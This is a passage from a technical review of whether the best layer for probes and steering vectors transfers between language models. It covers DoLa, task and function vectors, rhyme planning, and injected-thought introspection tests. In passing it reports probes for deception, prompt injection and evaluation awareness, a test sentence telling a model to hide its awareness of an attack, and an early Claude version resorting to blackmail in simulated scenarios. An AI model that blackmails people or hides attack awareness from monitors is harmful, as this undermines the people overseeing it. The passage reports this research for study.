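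$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\ell/L)\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell},$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ is the amount by which layer $\ell$ scores above the model's worst layer. This is an average relative depth in which better layers count for more, so a tiny change in one layer's score hardly affects it.

Properties such as word frequency appeared in early layers in all the models, and emotional and sensory properties appeared in later ones. Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the properties by depth in each model and correlated the rankings. When they averaged a word's vectors over 50 natural sentences, the correlation was above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. Rankings were more alike within encoders and within decoders than between the two types. A researcher who finds emotional tone deeper than word frequency in one decoder can reasonably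 expect the same order in another, but still has to find the layers.

### Broad plateaus and narrow peaks

If many layers score almost as well as the best one, sampling error can put the measured peak at almost any of them, so its position means little. Suppose two layers have true AUROCs that differ by $\delta$, and sampling error adds noise with standard deviation $s$ to the measured difference. If the noise is roughly normal, the worse layer scores higher with probability $\Phi(-\delta/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\delta = 0.004$ and $s = 0.01$, this probability is 0.34.

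The best layer for the deception probes in Gemma 3 ranges from 31% to 97% of the model's depth. But every layer past 30% has an AUROC above 0.996 in all four models, so any of them would have worked as an anchor layer. The study excluded earlier layers from the choice because the probes there might be picking up differences between system prompts. The best layer in the 1B model, layer 8 of 26, is the first one past that cut-off, and the best layer in the 4B model is the last layer of the network.

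In other studies, the loss from missing the best layer is only slightly larger. Sadeghi and Becker's preset layer was within 0.004 AUROC of the best of ten depths in each of their three models, averaged over three concepts. In *Confidently Wrong*, using the two-thirds layer in Llama-3.1-8B instead of the best layer, at the midpoint, lowered AUROC by 0.013.

The same probe can have a broad profile in one model and a narrow one in another. In one comparison, Dong and colleagues averaged the injection probe's strict-test AUROC over all layers. The average was 0.948 for Qwen3-8B, whose best layer reached 0.976, and 0.718 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose best layer reached 0.926. The Qwen3.5-9B probes averaged 0.982 on the training settings, so at most layers they fitted the training attacks without generalising to new ones. Using a late layer chosen on Qwen3-8B for Qwen3.5-9B therefore risks a large drop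 in AUROC. The reverse is much safer, because the AUROC on Qwen3-8B is already about 0.95 at layer 4.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that probes projecting activations onto a fixed direction stayed above 0.92 from the early layers onward in Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. In Qwen2.5, the same kind of probe dipped below 0.80 somewhere between layers 2 and 20. A different kind of probe stayed above 0.95 throughout, so the information was present even where the fixed-direction probe did poorly.

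A difference between layers can be statistically significant but too small to matter much. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared layers on 25 tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 27 was worse than layers 29 and 31 on 24 of the tasks. Layer 31 scored 0.838 and layer 29 scored 0.836, a difference that was significant in a paired test (p = 0.024). In Qwen 2.5 7B, no two of the tested layers differed significantly.

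The best layer is even less reliable when the probe's signal is weak. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probed 20 model variants for whether they register that they are being evaluated. The AUROC averaged over layers was between 0.46 and 0.66, mostly close to chance, while the best layers reached 0.60 to 0.86. Of the eight models studied in both base and instruction-tuned versions, two had the same best layer in both, and in the other six it moved by 20% to 64% of the depth. Instruction tuning may have caused some of these shifts, but when most layers are near chance, one layer may score highest just by luck.

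### Family, size, task or measurement?

The causes of these differences are easiest to separate when a study changes one factor at a time within a single model. This is possible for the measurement and the task, but harder for model size and hardest for model family.

Changing only the measurement can move the best layer a long way, even within one model. When Dong and colleagues changed the label in Qwen3-8B from "the latest tool result contains an injection" to "an injection has appeared anywhere so far", the best layer moved from 34 to 11. It also varied with which of four neighbouring tokens around the start of the agent's turn they read, from layer 24 to 34 in Qwen3-8B and from 2 to 14 in Qwen3.5-9B. The test data also affected the result. In Gemma-4-31B, the best layer was 53 on the strict test, but 7 when they added a sentence to every injected text telling the model not to encode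 any awareness of the attack. The probes were unchanged, and the best AUROC was about the same (0.951 and 0.956). Measurement also differs across their eight models, because the position of the token they read depends on each model's chat template.

Even the ordering of tasks by depth can depend on preprocessing. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Bouwens trained 128 probes on 215 prompts from 16 categories in four models. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable in earlier layers than others. Bouwens had standardised the activations with z-scores (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The resulting ranking of categories by depth correlated at only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations, and at 0.101 with the ranking from activations scaled to unit length. With 16 categories, a rank correlation must reach about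 0.5 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so neither figure is evidence that the rankings agree.

Sixteen categories are also too few to compare models finely. Bouwens calculates that the true correlation between two models' rankings would have to be about 0.65 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A standard approximation agrees, since $\operatorname{artanh}(0.65)\sqrt{16-3} \approx 2.80$, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 for 80% power. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late phases. Tikhomirova and Wulff's ranking rests on 58 properties and ten models, so it is better evidence for a shared order, although they too found that the method matters. Probing words in isolation gave sharper and later peaks than probing them in sentences, where scores stayed at 80–90% of the peak through much of the network.

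The task also fairly clearly affects which layer is best, since the studies compare tasks within one model, but the size of the effect varies. In each model, the best layers for Raj's seven behaviours were within two to four layers of one another, while those for the hallucination datasets in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* differed by a quarter of the model's depth. Datasets differ in more than subject, however, so answer length or difficulty may contribute to the shift.

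The evidence on how model size affects the best layer is inconsistent. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, the best relative depth rose from 0.68 to 0.83 between the smallest and largest Qwen3 model, but the distance from the end of the network barely changed, at 9, 11 and 11 layers. Counting back from the last layer would therefore have been a better rule than using relative depth. The same rule would fail for the injection probes in Qwen3.5, whose peaks are 17, 30 and 46 layers from the end in the 2B, 9B and 27B models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also probed for hallucination and found no steady trend with size in the Pythia models. The peak was at 45% of the depth with 160 million parameters, 47% with 1.4 billion and 25% with 6.9 billion. In the 410-million model, the peak was at the embeddings, before any layer had run, possibly because of an extraction error, according to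 the paper.

The best evidence on family comes from studies that applied the same procedure to models of similar size. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) found that idioms became distinguishable from literal sentences in the middle and late layers of Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma-3-1B, the distinction was clearest at the input and in the early layers, then faded. The layers Raj chose were later in Qwen2.5 than in the other three models for all seven behaviours. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* also found a later start in Qwen2.5. It scored each model's internal connections by how much they contribute to the pull of an irrelevant number on an answer. The important connections began in the middle to late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but earlier in Llama-3.1-8B. Within each model, the average depths for numbers that were too low and too high differed by less than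 0.01, so the gap between the two models is unlikely to be noise.

These results support a real difference between Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but they don't show that each model family has its own best depth. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B have the same developer and are almost the same size, yet their injection probes peak at opposite ends of the network. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, may be one reason. Dong and colleagues found that the probes peaked at layer 20 in the base versions of both models. However, they had to give the base models the conversations as plain text, so the format changed along with the training.

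Two families also differ in their number of layers, training data, tokeniser and chat template, and none of these studies varies one of these while holding the others fixed. The best layer also moved between Trott's Pythia models, which differed only in their random seed. A gap of a few layers between one model from each of two families is therefore weak evidence about the families.

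## When a published method fails on a new model, is the layer to blame?

The best layer differs between models, so when a published method has no effect on a newer model, using a layer chosen on an older model is an obvious possible cause. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, reran three well-known methods for changing a model's behaviour on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the failures remained even though the researchers searched over layers in every model.

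### Three methods and their layer settings

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", tries to make a model's answers more factual by comparing its last layer with an earlier one. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and so shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, noticed that in Meta's original LLaMA models the predictions for names and dates kept changing until the last few layers. DoLa therefore favours tokens whose probability has risen. If $q_N(x)$ is the last layer's probability for token $x$ and $q_M(x)$ is an earlier layer's, the token's score is

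$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}.$$

For each new token, DoLa contrasts the last layer's predictions with those of the layer $M$ whose predictions differ from them most, within a range of layers the researcher sets beforehand. It rules out any token whose final probability is below a fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's. Chuang and colleagues chose the range on validation data. In the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, it was the upper half for short answers (TruthfulQA) and the lower half for long passages (the FACTOR benchmark). When they contrasted with one fixed layer instead, layer 10 was best on one random tenth of the GSM8K training problems and layer 2 on another.

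The other two methods concern in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". Both compress the examples into a single vector and insert it into a prompt that has no examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) makes a task vector by recording the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. It then runs the model on a new query without examples and overwrites the arrow's residual stream at the same layer with the task vector. The layer is the only setting, and the paper chooses it for each model on a development set. With task vectors, the models kept 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10–20% when they had neither. The paper reports that accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all its models, whatever their depth.

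A function vector comes from attention heads. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built it in three steps:

1. Average each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled example answers, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Sum the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, and add the sum to the residual stream at one layer.

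This method has three settings: the layer, the number of heads and the strength of the added vector. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 in Llama 2 70B. They chose the layer by relative depth, about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). On queries that the models could answer when given ten examples, adding the vector raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B.

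### DoLa beyond the original LLaMA

Chuang and colleagues had tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA and, more briefly, on MPT-7B. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models from seven families. Their main measure on TruthfulQA was MC1, the share of questions on which the model scores the one true answer highest. DoLa raised MC1 from 0.26 to 0.32 in LLaMA 7B and from 0.23 to 0.26 in Pythia 6.9B. It made no difference in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), and it lowered MC1 from 0.44 to 0.39 in Qwen 2 72B. For Qwen 2 7B, the paper's main table shows a small loss and its appendix a small gain. On FACTOR, only LLaMA 7B improved by more than about a point, and Pythia got worse.

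The range of layers explains little of this. In Llama 3 8B, Da Silva and colleagues tried the lower half of the network, the middle half, the upper half and all layers, with $\alpha$ at its usual value of 0.1. MC1 was between 0.286 and 0.291 in every case, below the 0.320 the model reached without DoLa. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 brought it back to 0.317. In LLaMA 7B, changing the range also moved MC1 by less than 0.02, while setting $\alpha$ to 0 raised it from 0.255 to 0.318.

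The logit lens suggests why no range helps. In most of the models, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then rose at the same late layer. For two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$F(a) - F(b) = \log\frac{q_N(a)}{q_N(b)} - \log\frac{q_M(a)}{q_M(b)}.$$

If the earlier layer gives both tokens the same probability, the last term is zero and DoLa ranks them as the unmodified model does. If this is true at every early layer, no choice of $M$ can change the answer.

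Part of the original gain also came from the scoring. Chuang and colleagues added up $F$ over the tokens of each answer without first converting it into probabilities. The values were positive, so longer answers got higher totals. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the effect in LLaMA 7B without contrasting any layers, by adding a positive constant to every token's score. MC1 rose from 0.257 to 0.318, as much as with DoLa. On MC2, which measures how much of the total probability goes to true answers, correct scoring reduced DoLa's result from the published 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa. A replication can therefore fall short because the original result was too high, and searching over layers would not reveal this.

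### Function vectors and task vectors

For the other two methods, Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. (They left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the main task-vector results because of software changes.) They compared each model's accuracy with the vector and no examples, $\text{acc}_{\text{vec}}$, with its ordinary accuracy with five examples, $\text{acc}_{5}$. The peak recovery for a model and a task is

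$$\text{peak} = \max_{\ell,\,n,\,\lambda} \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{vec}}(\ell, n, \lambda)}{\text{acc}_{5}},$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $n$ the number of heads and $\lambda$ the strength. Task vectors have only $\ell$. The table gives the share of model-task pairs whose peak recovery reached each level.

| Method | 50% of five-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
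| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings fix the strength at 1 and allow two head counts (2 and 16 in small models, 2 and 64 in large ones), but they include a search over every layer. So in 80% of the pairs, no layer brought the model to 90% of its five-shot accuracy at the default strength and head counts. When Da Silva and colleagues tried eight strengths and eight head counts, another 32% of pairs reached that level, and the remaining 48% did not reach it at any setting tried.

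Da Silva and colleagues picked the best setting on the same 50 word pairs that they used to report accuracy. A model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads has 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 possible settings, so the best score is probably inflated. Some of the improvement from 20% to 52% may therefore be luck, but the failures are more convincing because they remained even after this search. The experiment had no condition with the layer fixed at the original one-third depth, so it doesn't show how many pairs would have failed there.

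In some cases the method clearly failed because the function vector included too few heads. GPT-J came close to its best accuracy on capital cities with a vector built from 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral-7B-v0.3 showed no effect on the same task until the vector included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and kept improving up to 512. Translating from English into other languages also tended to need 64 or 128 heads.

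Layer choice mattered a great deal for task vectors. Besides the peak, Da Silva and colleagues computed the average recovery over all layers, which was low even where the peak was high. For a hypothetical example, if a vector recovers 90% of five-shot accuracy at 4 of 32 layers and 10% at the rest, its average is (4 × 90 + 28 × 10)/32 = 20%, and a layer carried over from another model will probably miss the four good ones. Overwriting may contribute to such narrow peaks. At an early layer, the recorded vector may not yet contain the task, and at a late one, overwriting may erase what the model has already computed about the query. The best layers also varied widely across models and tasks, unlike the regular peaks in Hendel and colleagues' smaller sample. In Qwen2 7B, task vectors failed on many tasks at every layer.

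### Telling the causes apart

A replication that copies the published layer, strength and head count tests only one combination of settings. If accuracy is low, the method might work at another layer, or with another strength or number of heads, or it might not work on the new model at all. Any of these would produce the same low score, however many test examples are used, so telling them apart requires testing more settings.

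| Cause of failure | Experiment that identifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer | A sweep over layers, with the other settings unchanged, finds one that works | Task vectors with a high peak and a low average |
| Wrong strength or number of heads | The layer sweep fails, but a search over strengths and head counts at each layer succeeds | Function vectors for capital cities in Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
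| No layer works | The full search fails, although the model can do the task from examples | Task vectors on many tasks in Qwen2 7B |

The last diagnosis needs two checks. The model has to be able to do the task, which is why Da Silva and colleagues compare all their results with five-shot accuracy. The researcher's code also has to reproduce the published result on the original model, since a bug could produce the same results as a method that works nowhere. In such a check on GPT-J, task vectors worked about as well as in the original study.

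Searching one setting at a time can give the wrong answer, because layer and strength interact. Suppose the residual stream has length 20 at one layer and 80 at another. A vector of length 5 is a quarter of the stream's length at the first layer but only a sixteenth at the second. A layer sweep at a fixed strength can therefore reject a layer where a higher strength would have worked. Da Silva and colleagues searched layer, strength and head count together for function vectors. For DoLa they chose the layer range first and then $\alpha$, so they could have missed a good combination.

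Task vectors have no strength or head count to set, which makes it easier to establish that no layer works. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried every layer in two Qwen3 and two Llama models and picked the best on validation data. The task vectors scored 87–95% at capitalizing a sequence of letters but only 1–9% at reversing it, although the same models scored 22–67% at reversal with eight examples in the prompt. Function vectors also failed in some cases, but Xiong and colleagues always used the 20 strongest heads. Their 0% for English-to-French translation in Qwen3-4B could come from using too few heads, given how many that kind of task needed in the other study.

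A theoretical limit may explain the reversal failure. According to Xiong and colleagues, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that adding one vector can implement only a rank-one map, meaning one whose outputs all lie along a single direction. Reversing a list seems to need a higher-rank map, because each output depends on a different part of the input.

Even then, "no layer works" applies only to one kind of intervention. Xiong and colleagues' own method adjusts the output of every attention head at every layer, on the query and answer tokens as well as the fixed parts of the prompt. It reversed sequences with 31–60% accuracy. When they limited it to the fixed parts of the prompt in Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 39% to 8%. The examples had given the model what it needed for the task, but much of their effect was at tokens that a task vector doesn't change.

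Braun et al. (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that ordinary steering vectors work better when the activation differences between positive and negative training examples point in similar directions. They conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a coherent direction. A researcher can measure how closely these differences align at every layer before generating any text, which should help to show whether any layer is worth steering.

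The same reasoning applies to probes, but instead of setting a strength, the researcher chooses which token to read, which examples to train on and how to fit the classifier. For Dong and colleagues' injection probes in Qwen3.5-9B, the layer was clearly to blame, since most layers did poorly and the best one did well.

### Why might the models differ?

Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and context lengths, and found no pattern that matched the failures. They offer three other explanations as hypotheses.

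Many recent models go through mid-training, a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text with a much lower learning rate. This might delay the rise in answer probabilities until the late layers and so make DoLa fail. Da Silva and colleagues checked this only in OLMo, the one model whose intermediate checkpoints were available to them. They found no significant difference between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, and the late rise was already there after 100 billion tokens of training.

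Distillation, which trains a model partly to imitate a larger one, might also matter. Google trained Gemma 2 9B this way, and its logit lens, unlike the other models', gives the top token a probability near 1 in early layers. But this is a single model, and it differs from the rest in other ways too.

The amount, quality and style of the training data might also matter. Pythia and the original LLaMA, the two model families that gained most from DoLa on TruthfulQA, trained on about 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens. The other families in that test with published figures used 2 trillion or more. This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison covers few families, and older models differ from newer ones in many ways besides data. OLMo's late rise at 100 billion tokens also makes it doubtful that quantity is the only cause. A proper test would mean training models that differ in only one of these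 respects, which Da Silva and colleagues could not afford to do.

### Planning a rhyme on open models

The same ambiguity arises when the location carried over from another model is a token rather than a layer. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", the last word of the second line changed only if they intervened at the line break.

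In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's computation as sparse features. Each feature can write to several later layers. Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, applying the intervention at each token of the prompt in turn.

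In all seven combinations, as in Claude, the intervention had an effect at one position and almost none elsewhere. But that position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh, right next to where the model produces the rhyme. Intervening at the line break had no effect. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, reaching a probability of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. Random directions also usually had their largest effect at the last token, though it was much smaller. The location of the peak therefore partly reflects where any intervention affects the output most directly.

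Jacopin also found no sign of the planned-word features. Features that pointed towards the coming rhyme were no more common at the line break than in the middle of a line. In a further test, the prompt ended at the line break, so the model had to write the whole last line. Steering there made Gemma 2 2B start the line with the injected word in 703 of 720 samples, but it didn't redirect the rhyme.

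These negative results depend on the tools. Anthropic's researchers found their features by tracing a completion backwards through the model. Jacopin had no software to do this for the open transcoders on a single consumer graphics card, so he looked for features whose output directions resembled rhyming words. This search finds features that make a model say a word, but could miss a plan in another form. The open transcoders were also 10 to 2,000 times narrower than Anthropic's. The original report gives no steering strength, and the best strength in Jacopin's tests varied from 1 to 25 between combinations. In one combination, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme group changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times.

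Activation patching avoids most of these problems because it uses no features and has no strength to set. Jacopin paired poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Copying the residual stream at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer at once, moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching (p = 0.12). Patching one layer at a time moved it in 10. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%, so a wrong layer or strength is unlikely to explain the failure in Gemma 2 2B. The test doesn't rule out planning altogether, because the third line's last word stayed in the prompt and the model could still take the rhyme from there. Jacopin ran this test only on Gemma because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on such poems.

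Size may explain the difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin takes to be a hundred to a thousand times larger than the open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" over "a" because it was about to produce "accountant". When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen traced their features back from the models' outputs, so the limits of Jacopin's feature search can't explain their result.

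## Does the two-thirds-depth layer found in Claude carry over to other models?

One well-documented source of the two-thirds rule is an experiment on Claude Opus 4.1. Other researchers have since run versions of it on several open models. In the two models whose layers researchers searched most thoroughly, the effect was strongest at only a quarter to a third of the depth.

### Injecting a thought into Claude

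A language model can make plausible statements about itself that have no connection with its activations, so asking it about its internal state proves little. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed the activations and checked whether the answers changed too.

To make a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the residual stream at the last token before the response, and subtracted the average of the same recording for other words. The next prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. From just before this question to the end of the answer, the vector was active at a single layer. A second model judged the answers and counted a success when an answer met four criteria:

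1. It affirms that there is an injected thought.
2. It names the right concept.
3. It reports the injection before mentioning the concept.
4. It is coherent.

The third criterion matters because a model steered towards dust tends to start writing about dust, and could then infer from its own text that the concept was injected. These criteria are for grading answers, while Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four separate conditions. The model's description must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state described, that influence must not run through the model's own output, and the model must internally represent the state as its own. The experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition.

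Lindsey repeated the test with 50 words at roughly evenly spaced layers. In Opus 4.1, the success rate peaked sharply at about 20%, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. If each word counts once, that is ten successes out of 50, with a standard error of nearly six points. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. In other Claude models, the success rate usually peaked in the second half of the network, sometimes less sharply.

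This peak doesn't show where in the network detection happens, because Lindsey injected each vector at the same layer it was computed from. A high success rate at two-thirds depth could mean that vectors from that layer represent the concepts best, that later layers respond best to a change made there, or both. Separating these explanations would require injecting vectors from one layer at other layers. The best layer for computing a vector can differ from the best layer for injecting it, since McKenzie and colleagues got better steering in Llama-3.3-70B by applying directions from layer 50 at layer 33.

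Even within Opus 4.1, the best layer depended on the test. The two-thirds layer was best when the model had to name an injected word and also copy out an unrelated sentence. In another test, Lindsey forced the model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident, but it more often claimed the word as intended if the vector for "bread" had been injected while it read the earlier sentence. This effect peaked slightly past the halfway point, and injecting at the two-thirds layer did not produce it.

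### Where the peak falls in open models

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) ran the injected-thought test with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The concepts were injected at every fifth layer from 20 to 90 in Qwen and every tenth in Llama, at several strengths. Both models reported an injection most often at layer 30, in 53.9% of coherent answers for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. The lowest rates were 3.6% at layer 80 in Qwen and 4.3% at layer 70 in Llama. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

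Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and Llama 3.1 405B has 126, so layer 30 is 32% of the way through Qwen and 24% of the way through Llama. Two-thirds depth would be layer 63 in Qwen and layer 84 in Llama. The Llama sweep is too coarse to show that the layer number carries over better than relative depth, because with steps of ten layers, the true peak could be anywhere between 20 and 40.

The scoring also differs from Lindsey's in two ways that can move a peak. Lederman and Mahowald counted a report of an injection even when the model named the wrong concept, and they left incoherent answers out of the total. Suppose 90 of 100 answers at a late layer are incoherent, and three of the other ten report an injection. Their method gives a rate of 30%, while counting incoherent answers as failures gives 3%. Both models became less coherent at late layers, so including those answers would probably not move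 the peaks to later layers.

Counting only answers that name the right concept makes more difference. Their share was still highest at layer 30 in Llama (12.9%), but in Qwen it was highest at layer 70 (13.9%), which is 74% of the depth and much closer to the Claude result. However, a model can name a concept only because steering makes it talk about that concept. To test this in Qwen, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the answer began. The rate of reported injections barely changed, but the concept came up much less often when the injection had been at layers 50 to 90. At layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference. Lindsey likewise found that injecting at very late layers sometimes made Opus 4.1 mention the concept without reporting an injection.

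The wrong guesses also suggest that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate processes. In Qwen, 75% of the wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. If so, the success rate in the Claude experiment combines two processes that may have different best layers, and the layer where it peaks may not be the best for either one.

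Some of the reports were not about the model's own state. In one control, Lederman and Mahowald steered the model while it read a conversation with another model, then asked whether the other model had received an injection. The steered model had no evidence either way, but at many layers it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. The difference between the two questions was clearer in Qwen at layers 20 to 35, but the steered model made other false claims there too. At layer 30 and the highest strength, it claimed to feel hands in 29% of coherent answers, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so a habit of saying yes doesn't fully explain the peak at layer 30, but 53.9% probably overstates how often the model detected the injection.

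Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found much later peaks in other Qwen and Llama models, but they measured a different quantity. They injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B simultaneously, while the model processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked about it in the next turn, so the model could rely only on what it had stored about the earlier tokens. Using the logit lens, they measured the probability of "yes" after each layer. The injection began to raise this probability around layer 48, and the effect peaked at layers 58 to 62 before fading in the last two or three layers. In two 80-layer models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the intermediate predictions at layer 78 carried the most information about which concept had been injected.

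These are layers for reading out the answer. The study did not vary the injection layer, so its results cannot confirm or contradict that two-thirds depth is the best place to inject. Late peaks are also expected with the logit lens, which works best on layers whose contents are already close to an answer.

| Model | Measurement | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Injection layer for detecting and naming a concept | not given | about 0.67 |
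| | Injection layer for accepting a forced word as intended | not given | just over 0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | Injection layer for detecting | 30 of 94 | 0.32 |
| | Injection layer for naming | 70 of 94 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Injection layer for detecting and for naming | 30 of 126 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Readout layer for detecting | 58–62 of 64 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | Readout layer for naming | 78 of 80 | 0.98 |

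The prompt can matter as much as the layer, and it transfers no better between models. By default, an injection raised the probability of "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, largely because the model then said "yes" in 97% of trials without an injection.

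### A null result at layer 84

One independent researcher applied the two-thirds layer directly to Llama 3.1 405B. The main test used layer 84 of 126, two concepts (love, and text in capital letters), five strengths and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each combination. None of the 400 trials met all four criteria. At low strengths, the answers were coherent but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths the model named the concept in garbled text. Tests with finer steps in strength and tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 gave the same result.

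This is good evidence that the Claude recipe does not work on this model for these two concepts at these layers. If the success rate at one setting were 20%, as in Opus 4.1, the chance of no successes in 20 independent trials would be $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. But the 400 trials are much weaker evidence about concepts in general. Lindsey found that some concepts were not detected at strengths where others were. In the extreme case where a fifth of concepts always succeed and the rest never do, two concepts chosen at random would both fail with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$, however many trials the researcher ran.

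The null result also doesn't show that Llama 3.1 405B can't detect an injection. It comes entirely from layers 70 to 100, whereas Lederman and Mahowald found the highest detection rate at layer 30 and the lowest in their sweep at layer 70. The anchor layer is therefore a plausible cause of the failure.

Moving to layer 30 might not be enough to reproduce the 20%, though. Llama named the right concept in only 12.9% of coherent answers there, even though the judge accepted loosely related words as correct. The null result came from a model running at 8-bit precision, which might also have affected it. Distinguishing a wrong layer from other causes of a failed replication would require testing the original 50 concepts at both early and late layers.

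### Emotion vectors in Claude and in twelve small models

Researchers have also tried to reproduce Claude's emotion vectors in open models. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a web summary of the research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and the researchers derived the vectors from its activations as it read the stories back. The vectors were most active on passages about the matching emotion. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of simulated scenarios, and steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate.

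The summary does not give the layer. It may not be the same layer as in the injected-thought experiment, which used a different Claude model and a different test.

Jeong's comparison of 12 small models does give the layer for each, but chooses it by a different criterion. Anthropic judged its vectors by the text they respond to and by their effect on behaviour. Jeong computed a vector for each of 21 emotions from short passages, subtracted the average of the 21 from each, and chose the layer where the mean cosine similarity between pairs of vectors was lowest.

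This criterion is weaker than it looks. Once their average has been subtracted, the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{21}$ add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} v_i \cdot v_j.$$

If the vectors all have the same length, the mean cosine similarity between pairs must be $-1/20 = -0.05$, whatever their directions. Vectors spread evenly in all directions would score −0.05, and so would three tight clusters of seven emotions, 120° apart. In the clustered case, the 63 pairs within clusters have a cosine of 1 and the 147 pairs across clusters have −0.5, which averages to −0.05. No arrangement can score lower, and unequal lengths generally raise the score. For example, if one emotion is far from the rest, the other 20 vectors all point partly away from it and therefore resemble one another. The criterion avoids layers that a few emotions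 dominate, but it doesn't measure how well a probe could tell the emotions apart, so a layer that Jeong calls best may not be the best for probing or steering.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
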